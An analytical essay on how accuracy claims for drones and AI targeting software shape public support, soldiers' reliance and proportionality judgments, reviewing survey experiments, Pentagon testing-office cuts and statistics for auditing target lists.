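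In the summer of 2013, Walsh and Schulzke recruited 731 Americans online for an experiment like the second one. They gave each person one of four invented news stories about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts near people's homes in Pakistan. In one story, drones would watch the hideouts by video and fire highly accurate missiles, and only 3% of the people killed in similar strikes the year before had been civilians. Another story gave the same figure for piloted aircraft. In the other two, pilots would drop bombs from high altitude without being able to see whether civilians were nearby, and civilians had made up 35% or 50% of past deaths.

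Participants first gave their opinion of the plan. All of them then read that the attack had killed the insurgents' leaders and some nearby civilians, and they answered more questions, including how much the United States should pay each victim's family. The compensation figures below are converted from a nine-point scale.

| Planned attack | Opinion of the plan beforehand (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | Average compensation proposed | Change in dissatisfaction after the deaths (5-point scale) |
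|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, 3% civilians | 2.36 | About $30,300 | +0.63 |
| Piloted aircraft, 3% civilians | 2.32 | About $26,600 | +0.59 |
| High-altitude bombs, 35% civilians | 3.01 | About $27,700 | −0.09 |
| High-altitude bombs, 50% civilians | 3.14 | About $27,300 | −0.09 |

People who expected a precise attack approved of it more beforehand and were more disappointed afterwards. This partly supports the view that precision claims raise the standard, but people who start out more satisfied also have more room to become dissatisfied. Walsh and Schulzke report the size of the change but not the final levels. To use invented numbers, if dissatisfaction rose from 2.6 to 3.2 in the drone group and stayed near 3.5 in the bombing groups, participants would still have judged the drone strike less harshly after it killed civilians.

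The results on compensation are weaker than they first appear. Participants proposed about $3,000 more for victims of drones than for victims of bombs, but no more for victims of piloted aircraft than for victims of bombs, even though the story described piloted aircraft as being as precise as drones. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that even a remote risk to pilots made people less generous. If so, the extra money for drone victims was a response to the pilots' safety as well as to precision.

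The two bombing stories differed only in the percentage, so comparing them is the only test of the effect of a number by itself. Raising the civilian share from 35% to 50% barely changed any of the answers. The description of the weapon may have influenced people more than the statistic did, although both percentages were so high that participants may have seen little difference between them.

Disappointment also differs from a legal judgment of proportionality, which depends on the harm the commander expected. Participants reacted most strongly to the deaths the commander had least reason to expect, so an army could lose public support over a strike that a court would find lawful.

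### What people infer about the target

Suchman worries that people confuse a weapon's accuracy with the correct choice of target. A second experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, with 1,713 people, is relevant to this concern. All participants read about a planned drone strike on insurgents in Yemen. In half of the versions, intelligence agencies had identified the insurgents and were confident that they could fire when no civilians were nearby. In the other half, the drones would fire at people who appeared to be insurgents, such as men of military age, and officials admitted that some of the dead might not be active members of the group.

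Support was lower for the second plan, although the weapon was the same. In the regression, how officials chose targets mattered about twice as much as whether the insurgents had attacked the United States or only Yemen. People evidently can separate a missile's accuracy from the choice of target when someone explains how officials choose. Brennan's listeners in 2012 got no such explanation of signature strikes.

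Some versions added that the strike would violate international law, and this reduced support whatever else the story contained. Versions that said it *might* violate the law, and that experts disagreed, reduced support in only two of four comparisons. Walsh and Schulzke point out that real news stories usually resemble these more uncertain versions. A legal dispute over whether a strike was proportionate may therefore have little effect on public opinion.

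The word "accident" seems to have more effect. According to Inkstick, a security policy magazine, Roblin ran six survey experiments for a dissertation, two of them on nationally representative samples. Support for the use of force fell as the descriptions of civilian deaths changed from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. This is good evidence for part of Zehfuss's argument, because it means officials gain support by calling a foreseeable death an accident. Roblin also found that people seemed to reason morally rather than legally, and that they cared about civilians even when a strike was militarily effective.

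### Assumptions that come with a weapon

Participants fill in details that a story leaves out. In earlier work, Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans supported drone strikes more than attacks by ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that people had inferred something about the mission from the choice of weapon. Leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so a reader who learns that a drone will be used might conclude that sending soldiers would be reckless.

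McDonald and Walsh ran three new experiments in which participants learned that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed.

Their warning applies to precision claims too. Someone who reads that only 3% of the dead were civilians may infer that the missiles are accurate, but also that the intelligence is good, the commanders are careful, or the targets are important. Any of these beliefs could explain the disappointment when civilians die. An experimenter could reduce the problem by telling every group that the same commanders chose the target from the same intelligence, and varying only the weapon.

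Walsh and Schulzke also tested a version of Cortright's concern that drones make force too easy to choose. Nearly 1,150 people read about a planned attack by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. In half of the stories, an official called the decision easy because the alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were unlikely to work. In the other half, he called it difficult because the alternatives probably would work. Participants who read that the alternatives would probably work were 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was about as large for drones as for troops.

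This result is evidence against the idea that drones make the public indifferent to peaceful options. Leaders may act differently from the public, because they know more about the alternatives and have to deal with the consequences if soldiers die.

### A slightly better machine

Autonomous weapons offer a harder test for claims of accuracy, because many people dislike them. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between two drones. In the scenario, a UN-backed force planned to attack a suspected training camp of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, in a village where civilians lived. A human pilot would choose the targets for one drone, and a computer program would choose them for the other.

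Only 7% of the group that read nothing about errors chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read how often each drone had led to civilians being mistaken for insurgents in previous operations. The researchers compared the odds in each group, which are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not. The approximate percentages below are derived from those comparisons.

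- **Equal risk for both drones.** The odds doubled, which implies that about 13% chose the autonomous drone.
- **Slightly lower risk for the autonomous drone.** The odds were about ten times higher than with equal risk, so roughly 60% chose it.
- **Much lower risk for the autonomous drone.** The odds rose by another quarter, to about 66%, but this last increase could easily be chance.

Participants seem to have cared a great deal about which drone made fewer mistakes but much less about how many fewer. A government that wanted public support for an autonomous weapon would therefore need to claim only that it makes slightly fewer mistakes than human pilots.

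The researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which the researchers used to help choose their own figures, suggest that about one in eight people killed by American drones was a civilian. The two measures differ slightly, but people who expect that many errors would probably find almost any official figure reassuring.

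This is the strongest experimental evidence that accuracy makes force easier to justify, at least to the public. It also shows how much influence the person supplying the number can have. Participants had no reason to doubt the researchers' figures and saw no rival estimate. In a real debate, an official's figure might compete with a much higher one from journalists, as it did in Iraq.

Participants who read that the two risks were equal and that officers would have to answer for any unlawful deaths were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than those who read only about the risks. In a third survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. They were about as likely to support the weapon as the other respondents.

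Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error. Support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which suggests that the earlier result did not depend on Boko Haram being the target.

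### Who gets the blame

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much of the decision a drone made by itself. Participants blamed the operator less for mistaken civilian deaths when the drone had more autonomy.

Blaming the operator less is reasonable if the operator really had less control. But if an army's software only recommends targets, officials could emphasise human judgment beforehand and then exaggerate the software's role in a bad decision to deflect blame. The result covers only the operator, so it doesn't show whether people shifted the blame to commanders, the manufacturer or nobody. If they shifted it to the commanders who adopted the software, autonomy might increase scrutiny where it matters most.

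Zwald and colleagues also found that the level of autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is hard to reconcile with the guesses of 55% and 37% that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka collected. People may answer a general question about reliability differently from a question about the chance of killing the wrong person, so it is risky to draw conclusions from any single wording.

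### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Armies make most targeting decisions long before the public hears about them, so soldiers' responses to claims of accuracy matter more than the public's. Critics of targeting software often assume that soldiers will show automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption in the experiments that found strong algorithm aversion among Israeli military personnel. Participants used the replica targeting system to decide whether to approve strikes, and the researchers varied whether the information came from human intelligence officers or software.

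According to Shereshevsky's summary of the work, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from people, but the gap disappeared when participants received more detail. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the best direct evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to software, because the participants belonged to an army that uses such systems. They trusted the software less than a person, but they may still have trusted both too much. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and participants approve 60 when an officer proposes them and 50 when software does. They would show algorithm aversion but still approve at least ten unjustified strikes proposed by software.

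The effect of explanations also has two possible interpretations. The abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduces, says that explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. An officer who can see that software flagged a man because of a phone the man bought last week may realise that the phone used to belong to someone else. But a detailed explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. To separate these effects, researchers would need to include recommendations they knew were wrong and compare how many participants rejected them with and without an explanation.

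### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues did include wrong recommendations. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of about the same age who had attended university. The civilians came from nine countries and had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

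In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

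The researchers think military education may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

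Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% is probably far too high. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm's advice differed from the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with algorithmic advice in four out of nine rounds, would have produced about 524 trials with such advice, nearly the same as the 516 they analysed. This suggests they counted every trial with algorithmic advice. If so, many of the apparent rejections were people keeping a first answer that was already right.

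The effect of the testing label is the most interesting result for understanding what precision claims do. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The label had almost no effect on the young civilians, although it did influence the full group of 9,000 adults from which the researchers had selected them.

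Kahn and colleagues reasonably interpret the cadets' reaction as a sign of good judgment, since a well-tested system deserves more trust in practice. But in this experiment, advice with the better label was no more likely to be correct, so cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. The experiment therefore supports part of the critics' case, because a claim of testing with no results to back it up changed what future officers did. The effect was modest, since the cadets seldom changed their answers under either label.

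Real accuracy can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who checks 100 recommendations a day will find about ten mistakes if the software is wrong one time in ten. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, he will find about one mistake every ten days, and he will find it hard to examine every recommendation as if it might be wrong. The more accurate software still makes far fewer mistakes, unless the army uses it to attack many more targets.

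The experiment covered only one kind of automation bias, in which people act on bad advice. It could not detect another kind, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer using software that searches for schools near a target might not look for one himself if the software finds nothing. This second error may be more dangerous for civilians.

### Why soldiers may act differently in war

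The experiments on Israeli personnel and on cadets are hard to reconcile with Abraham's account of officers in Gaza approving names in about 20 seconds. The reports could be wrong about the speed, as Kahn and colleagues suspect.

Both may also be right. Participants in an experiment decide as individuals, whereas an intelligence officer follows procedures. He could privately distrust the software but still approve its recommendations because his commander had told him they were good enough. Kahn and colleagues similarly point out that standing orders could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would not call this automation bias, because the mistake belongs to senior officers, but civilians face the same danger.

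A participant who sees ten aircraft in a session has little time to become complacent, but an officer who has approved hundreds of names without ever learning that one was wrong may gradually stop looking for mistakes. Participants also know that researchers will examine their answers, while an officer at war may expect that nobody will ever review his decisions.

Time pressure could either increase or reduce reliance on the software. A short deadline leaves less time to check the software, but it may also lead people to stick with their first impression and ignore the advice. The 7- and 10-second limits in the aircraft task reproduce some of this pressure, but not the fear of letting an enemy escape or the knowledge that a wrong answer could kill someone.

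More realistic simulations have produced a third result. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which people had to decide whether to shoot, with or without information from AI. The AI made no detectable difference to their decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. This result may apply well to a soldier looking at a man in a doorway, but it is less relevant to an officer who sees only a name and a score unless he asks for more evidence.

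The experiments on the public also leave out disputes over civilian deaths. Walsh and Schulzke told their participants as fact that civilians had died. After a real strike, the army may deny the deaths for months or say the dead were fighters. Critics of precision claims think people who trust the weapon will also trust the denial. An experiment that presents the deaths as established cannot test this, so its results are not evidence against it.

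### From soldiers and voters to judges

The participants in these experiments were members of the public and soldiers, so their answers are only indirect evidence about judges. A judge has more time than a cadet with a 7-second limit and hears from lawyers for both sides.

Judges also learn the facts in a different order from Walsh and Schulzke's participants, who heard how precise the weapon was, formed an expectation, and were disappointed. Judges normally start with the deaths and hear about the weapon's precision later, from the side defending the strike, so they may never form the expectation that made the public more critical. But hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was once the outcome is known, could make a judge too strict about a forecast that was reasonable when the commander relied on it.

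The testing label in the aircraft task resembles the warnings that Wisconsin requires for risk scores after *Loomis*, since both encourage caution without giving an error rate. Cadets relied less on an adviser that was still being tested, but the young civilians did not. If judges respond to warnings as the cadets did, they would become more cautious about scores in general.

But general caution does not help anyone identify the bad advice. Suppose a judge receives ten risk scores, three of them badly wrong, and a warning persuades him to give each score half as much weight. The three bad scores will influence him less, but so will the seven good ones, and he still won't know which scores are wrong. To correct a particular mistake, he would need evidence about that defendant, such as an error in the record of previous convictions.

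### A claim, a death and a judgment

None of these researchers gave people an accuracy figure, then described a bad outcome, and then asked whether the expected harm was excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Walsh and Schulzke came closest, but the 3% in their story was the civilian share of past deaths, not the accuracy of a weapon or identification, and they asked about satisfaction, compensation and an apology. Rosendorf and his co-authors used figures for misidentification, but their scenarios ended before the strike. Kahn and colleagues gave participants a claim about testing and then wrong advice, but nobody died in the story and the question was about the type of aircraft.

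A study combining these elements could begin with three versions of a story about a strike on a house. One would include no claim about the software that chose the target, another would describe it as precise, and the third would state that it identifies people correctly 90% of the time. The strike would kill a family in every version. Half of the participants would read that the army admitted this, and the other half would read that the army claimed the dead were fighters.

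Participants would first say whether the strike was proportionate, given what the commander knew. They could then open as many documents as they liked from a list that included the test behind the 90% figure, the video of the strike and the intelligence on the target. The number of documents they opened would directly measure scrutiny, which the existing experiments do not.

If precision claims weaken scrutiny, people who read the 90% figure should open fewer documents, especially when the army denies the deaths. If the claims raise the standard, they should open more and be more likely to call the strike disproportionate. If people simply give accuracy its proper weight, they should be more willing to accept the commander's decision but just as interested in the test behind the figure. Telling some participants that this was one of 13,000 strikes would show whether they care about the total.

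Some people might find 90% accuracy alarming, because it means that one person in ten is misidentified. Others, like those who guessed that drones misidentify their targets a third or half of the time, might find it impressive. Researchers would therefore learn more by testing several figures than by treating one as typical.

The researchers would also need about 390 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who ask for the test results. This is easy with the public, and Rosendorf and his co-authors surveyed 999 Americans in three days. It is much harder with judges or military lawyers, who are few and busy and already disagree about proportionality. With 50 judges in each group, the researchers could expect to detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to about 24%.

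## What independent verification can and cannot do

People who doubt an accuracy claim can examine the test behind it only if someone has run one and will share it. Verification is independent when the checker neither sells nor operates the system and compares the claim with what happened. Some of the best-known figures do not meet this standard. Israeli intelligence staff produced the 90% figure for Lavender by checking their own army's list, and ShotSpotter calculated its 97% figure from errors that its customers reported.

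### Five kinds of check

| Check | Who gets access | Who usually pays | What often stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test before use | Testers whom the maker or operator invites | The maker or operator | Training data, detailed results |
| Audit of a sample of flags | Government auditors, or the operator's own staff | Taxpayers | In war, the flags and the reasons for them |
| Count of harm on the ground | Journalists, campaigners, UN investigators | Newspapers, donors, governments | The aim point and the intelligence |
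| Inquiry after a strike | Usually the military that carried it out | Taxpayers | The evidence, sometimes the findings |
| Disclosure in court | Judges and lawyers | The parties and taxpayers | Classified evidence, trade secrets |

In a laboratory, testers know the right answer for every image, so they can count both the people the software misses and those it wrongly flags. But they can't reproduce every place where someone will use it. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", so it relies partly on simulations, which testers must keep comparing with physical tests. Human Rights Watch says that data from one war may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another.

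Auditing a sample of a system's flags measures its positive predictive value in real use, which is the share of flags that are correct. City auditors did this with gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York. But auditing only flags reveals nothing about the people or gunshots that the system missed.

Investigators who count harm on the ground can find deaths the operator doesn't know about, as Khan and Gopal did in their Iraq survey, but they can seldom determine the cause. A reporter in a ruined house can establish that a family died there, but not whether the bomb hit its aim point or whether software proposed the house as a target.

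Military investigators can watch the video of a strike and read the information the commander had. But they usually work for the organisation that carried out the strike, and they often start only after somebody complains. Israel's Supreme Court tried to correct this in 2006 by requiring independent investigations after targeted killings.

Court is the only place where an opponent can question the evidence directly. This happens only if someone sues and the lawyers make accuracy an issue. They did so in *Bridges*, over possible bias, but not in the later London case.

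### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after American rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It neither buys the weapons nor commands the troops who use them, so it is the nearest thing the Pentagon has to an independent checker.

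In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times (2025), he said it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. A year later the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
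| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

A protest letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126 posts, so the two counts may cover different groups of staff. By either count, the office lost at least about two-thirds of its civilian posts within weeks and had recovered some by January.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon stopped a contract with the institute that stored it. They feared that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, and some staff suspected that the armed services might use that route to avoid realistic tests.

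The public can now see less of what the Pentagon's weapons testing office finds. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a letter in which Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross say the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, and demand an explanation. The latest report has a chapter on the Precision Strike Missile, which UN investigators say killed 22 people in Lamerd. Test results could help outsiders judge how widely the missile's pellets spread, but would not explain why anyone would have aimed it near a sports complex.

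A different Pentagon office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, leads oversight of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. The central office writes guidance, but the armed services and agencies carry it out. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that, as of February, the team responsible for the guidance had filled three of its ten posts. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output.

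Ten systems out of 378 are too few to show how common the problem is. But the timing is awkward, because the Pentagon decided in March to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme. Officials promised the change would ensure rigorous testing (DefenseScoop, 2026). That promise will be hard to keep unless the Pentagon hires more testers.

### One acknowledged death

Britain has bombed the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria for a decade and has acknowledged killing one civilian. Forces News counted more than 1,700 British strikes when that was already the only acknowledged death. At the rate the American-led coalition reported for its own strikes in Iraq, about 11 of the 1,700 would have killed civilians, and Khan and Gopal's survey suggests that the coalition's reported rate was far too low. British pilots may have been more careful or attacked less populated areas. But Britain couldn't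 send investigators to the sites in Syria, so officials had to rely largely on what they could see from a distance.

Airwars asked the Ministry of Defence for the documents assessing the one death, to learn how officials decide whether a strike has killed someone. The ministry refused, citing national security, and the dispute went to a tribunal in November 2023. The London Review of Books reports that part of the hearing was held in private so the ministry could present classified evidence. When Airwars' side asked whether Britain assessed civilian harm the same way the United States did, a ministry official would describe only how the ministry recorded strikes.

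The ministry won, but Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'* quotes the judges as warning that the "absence of any published [civilian harm] procedure at all" could damage public trust. The lack of a published procedure matters more than the secrecy of one file, because an outsider who knew the procedure could judge whether it would detect most deaths without seeing any particular case.

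The ministry's own review has since reached a similar view. It recommended new procedures for tracking and investigating harm, more use of open sources such as online videos, and a restored system for compensating victims, according to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* (2026). In November 2026 the campaign group Action on Armed Violence was still criticising the ministry for failing to record civilian harm (Overton, *Autonomous military targeting*, 2026). British forces have tested a prototype called ASGARD, which is meant to cut the time between finding and attacking a target from hours or days to minutes. If Britain adopts ASGARD without a reliable way to count civilian deaths, nobody will be able to tell whether faster targeting made civilians safer.

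### How much 300 checks can show

Auditors don't need to examine every flag. Suppose that software has put 10,000 names on a list, and independent reviewers investigate 300 of them chosen at random. They find that 270 are correct, or 90%. The usual margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) = 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points.*

The true accuracy is therefore probably between 86.6% and 93.4%, and the list contains somewhere between 660 and 1,340 mistakes. (If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 19 in 20 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure.)

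The margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample, so checking 300 random names gives nearly the same precision for Lavender's list of 37,000 as for a list of 10,000. If 30 of the 300 were wrong, that would imply between about 2,400 and 5,000 mistakes on Lavender's list. Auditors who want to halve the margin must check four times as many names.

Even if 300 random checks of a list find no mistakes, its error rate could still be about 1%, because a list with that rate would produce a clean sample of 300 about one time in 20. On a list of 10,000 names, 1% is 100 people. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, so showing that fewer than 1 name in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 checks without a mistake.

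Estimates for smaller groups are much less precise. If 30 of the 300 names belong to police officers and 27 of those are correct, their accuracy is also 90%, but the margin of error grows to about 11 percentage points. An auditor who wants to know whether the software is less accurate for one group has to plan a larger sample of that group from the start.

All this takes little staff time by military standards. If each check takes two hours, 300 checks take 600 hours, or one working week for 15 analysts.

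### What a larger sample will not fix

Someone has to decide what counts as a correct name. Suppose the 270 people correctly named all have some link to an armed group, but 60 of them are clerks, relatives or doctors who don't fight. On the same 300 files, the software is then 90% accurate at finding people with links but only 70% accurate at finding fighters, and about 3,000 of the 10,000 people on the list are not fighters. A commander needs the 70% figure, but an army that wants to advertise its software would prefer to publish the 90%.

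Reviewers may also be unable to decide whether some names are correct. If they confirm 180 names, reject 20 and can't settle another 100, the accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 93%. An official who leaves out the 100 unresolved names can report 90%. Checking another 3,000 names in the same way wouldn't narrow the range, because about 1,000 of them would also be unresolved. Unresolved cases also made it impossible to say how many of New York's gunshot alerts were real.

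Auditors also need evidence that the software didn't use. If they only reread the same phone records, they measure agreement instead of accuracy.

The sample must also be random. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 names have thick files and are 95% correct, while the other 7,000 have thin files and are 75% correct. The list as a whole is 81% correct. Reviewers who check only the thick files because they're easier will report about 95%, and checking 1,500 of them will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Military reviews that begin with a complaint have a similar bias.

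Finally, a test result may no longer apply once the operator lowers the cut-off score, updates the software or uses it in a different climate. Auditors can deal with this by continuing to check a random sample of flags. If they examine 50 a week, they should find about 20 mistakes in four weeks when the error rate is 10% and about 40 when it has risen to 20%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

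### Have checks changed any decisions?

Independent verification has a mixed record. In the EU's passenger data case, the known error rate affected the safeguards the judges required. Reporters' evidence helped get the Pentagon to admit its mistake in Kabul, and London's police commissioned a laboratory test after *Bridges*.

Other checks had little effect. Most of Chicago's councillors voted to keep ShotSpotter three years after the inspector general published his findings. GAO got Pentagon officials to concede that the F-117's 80% hit rate was exaggerated, but only years after the Gulf War. Khan and Gopal published their survey almost five years before the Pentagon adopted its plan to reduce civilian harm, and the plan followed press reports of other strikes.

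These few prominent cases can't establish a rule. But most of the checks that changed something reached a person who could act on them while the system was still in use and had to respond in public or in a judgment. The councillors in Chicago could act but didn't have to.

### Audits of strikes that used AI

After the attack on the school in Minab, Brian Hudson proposed a "civilian stop rule" in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), published by the website Foreign Policy In Focus. He borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to stop using the AI system involved for similar missions. An independent reviewer would examine the data and the approvals, and the government would have to explain publicly what the software had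 done. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has also recommended that armies review attacks afterwards, and retest or suspend AI systems when their reliability is in doubt.

Suspending a tool after confirmed deaths would fill a gap in the Senate's bills, which don't require a pause after a disaster. The rule would probably have applied to Minab within days, but it might never have applied in Somalia, where outsiders seldom reached the sites of strikes. It would also give officers a reason not to find bodies, because they could lose a tool they depend on if they confirmed a death. For both reasons, someone outside the chain of command should decide whether to suspend a tool.

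Auditors could also investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. This could have done much to settle the dispute over Iraq. If the coalition was right that one strike in 157 killed civilians, a random sample of 30 would probably have included no such strikes. If the rate was one in five, as in the places Khan and Gopal visited, the sample would have included about six. If auditors could not reach some sites, they could have reported how many, so that readers knew how much remained uncertain.

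### Secrecy, speed and false comfort

Auditors with security clearance can read secret material and publish a summary. The most common objection to outside checks is that enemies will learn from them, which is a good reason to keep some details secret, such as the features that make software mistake one vehicle for another. But since cleared auditors can protect those details, it is a poor reason to refuse all checks. American law already requires the director of the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report. The public still has to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the army that is defending its own strike.

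Armies also object that testing takes time they don't have. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first, and an army that waits for perfect software may lose soldiers whom imperfect software could have saved. But an audit of 300 names need not delay operations, because analysts can keep choosing targets by older methods during the audit. An army can also run new software for a few weeks without acting on the recommendations, then compare them with its analysts' choices.

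Human Rights Watch argues that armies must not learn how a system behaves by using it on real people, and that withdrawing it afterwards is not a sufficient safeguard. This is a strong argument against relying on audits after strikes, which come too late for the people those strikes killed, but it does not weaken the case for auditing recommendations before anyone acts on them.

A more troubling objection is that audits lend respectability to systems that don't deserve it. West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when researchers described it as extensively tested, and ShotSpotter could advertise an audit it had paid for. The Pentagon's policy for "responsible AI" describes trust as a way to overcome hesitation and speed up adoption, so the officials who check the software must also encourage people to use it.

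The danger is greatest when the public hears only that a system passed an audit. It is smaller when auditors publish the number of mistakes, the unresolved cases and the test conditions, and have the power to stop the system. Refusing all audits wouldn't stop these systems from seeming respectable, because governments can make confident claims without audits, as Brennan did.

Even a perfect audit can't show that a use of force is proportionate. A list of 10,000 names might be 99% correct but consist mostly of junior fighters, and attacks on them would achieve almost nothing and kill many families. A police camera might never flag the wrong person and still scan half a million faces to find people who missed a court date. Auditors can supply some of the information a judge needs, including the number of people harmed, but they can't decide whether that harm is proportionate.

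### What to ask before giving a claim any weight

Commanders already have a duty to ask questions. The ICRC's commentary on the 1977 Protocol requires "a serious check" of the accuracy of target information, as Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, points out. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, wants commanders to ask how accurate a piece of intelligence is and on what basis, what else could explain it, and what other evidence might disprove it. A judge, legislator or minister who hears a claim of precision can adapt her questions:

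1. What did the testers measure: where the bomb lands, who the target is, how many innocent people the system flags, or how many flags are right?
2. What counted as a correct answer, and what evidence did the testers have that the software did not?
3. How many cases did they check, did they choose them at random, and how many could they not resolve?
4. Have the software, the cut-off score, the watchlist or the location changed since then?
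5. Who did the checking, who paid, and could they have published a bad result?
6. What happened in the cases that went wrong? One error could be an empty shed or a school.
7. How would trained people, or a less harmful method, have done on the same cases?

If the operator can't answer the first four questions, the decision-maker should give the claim of precision no weight and judge the strike or surveillance on the remaining evidence, without assuming the system is inaccurate. Whether doubt then counts for or against the government depends on who has the burden of proof.

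A commander may have ten minutes to get answers, compared with a legislator's months, so his staff should settle most of these questions before the fighting starts and give him the results with their limits. He then has to check only what no earlier test could have covered, such as when someone last photographed the building. Voss warns that a photograph shows a single moment and that analysts may need to check again, which might have saved the school in Minab.
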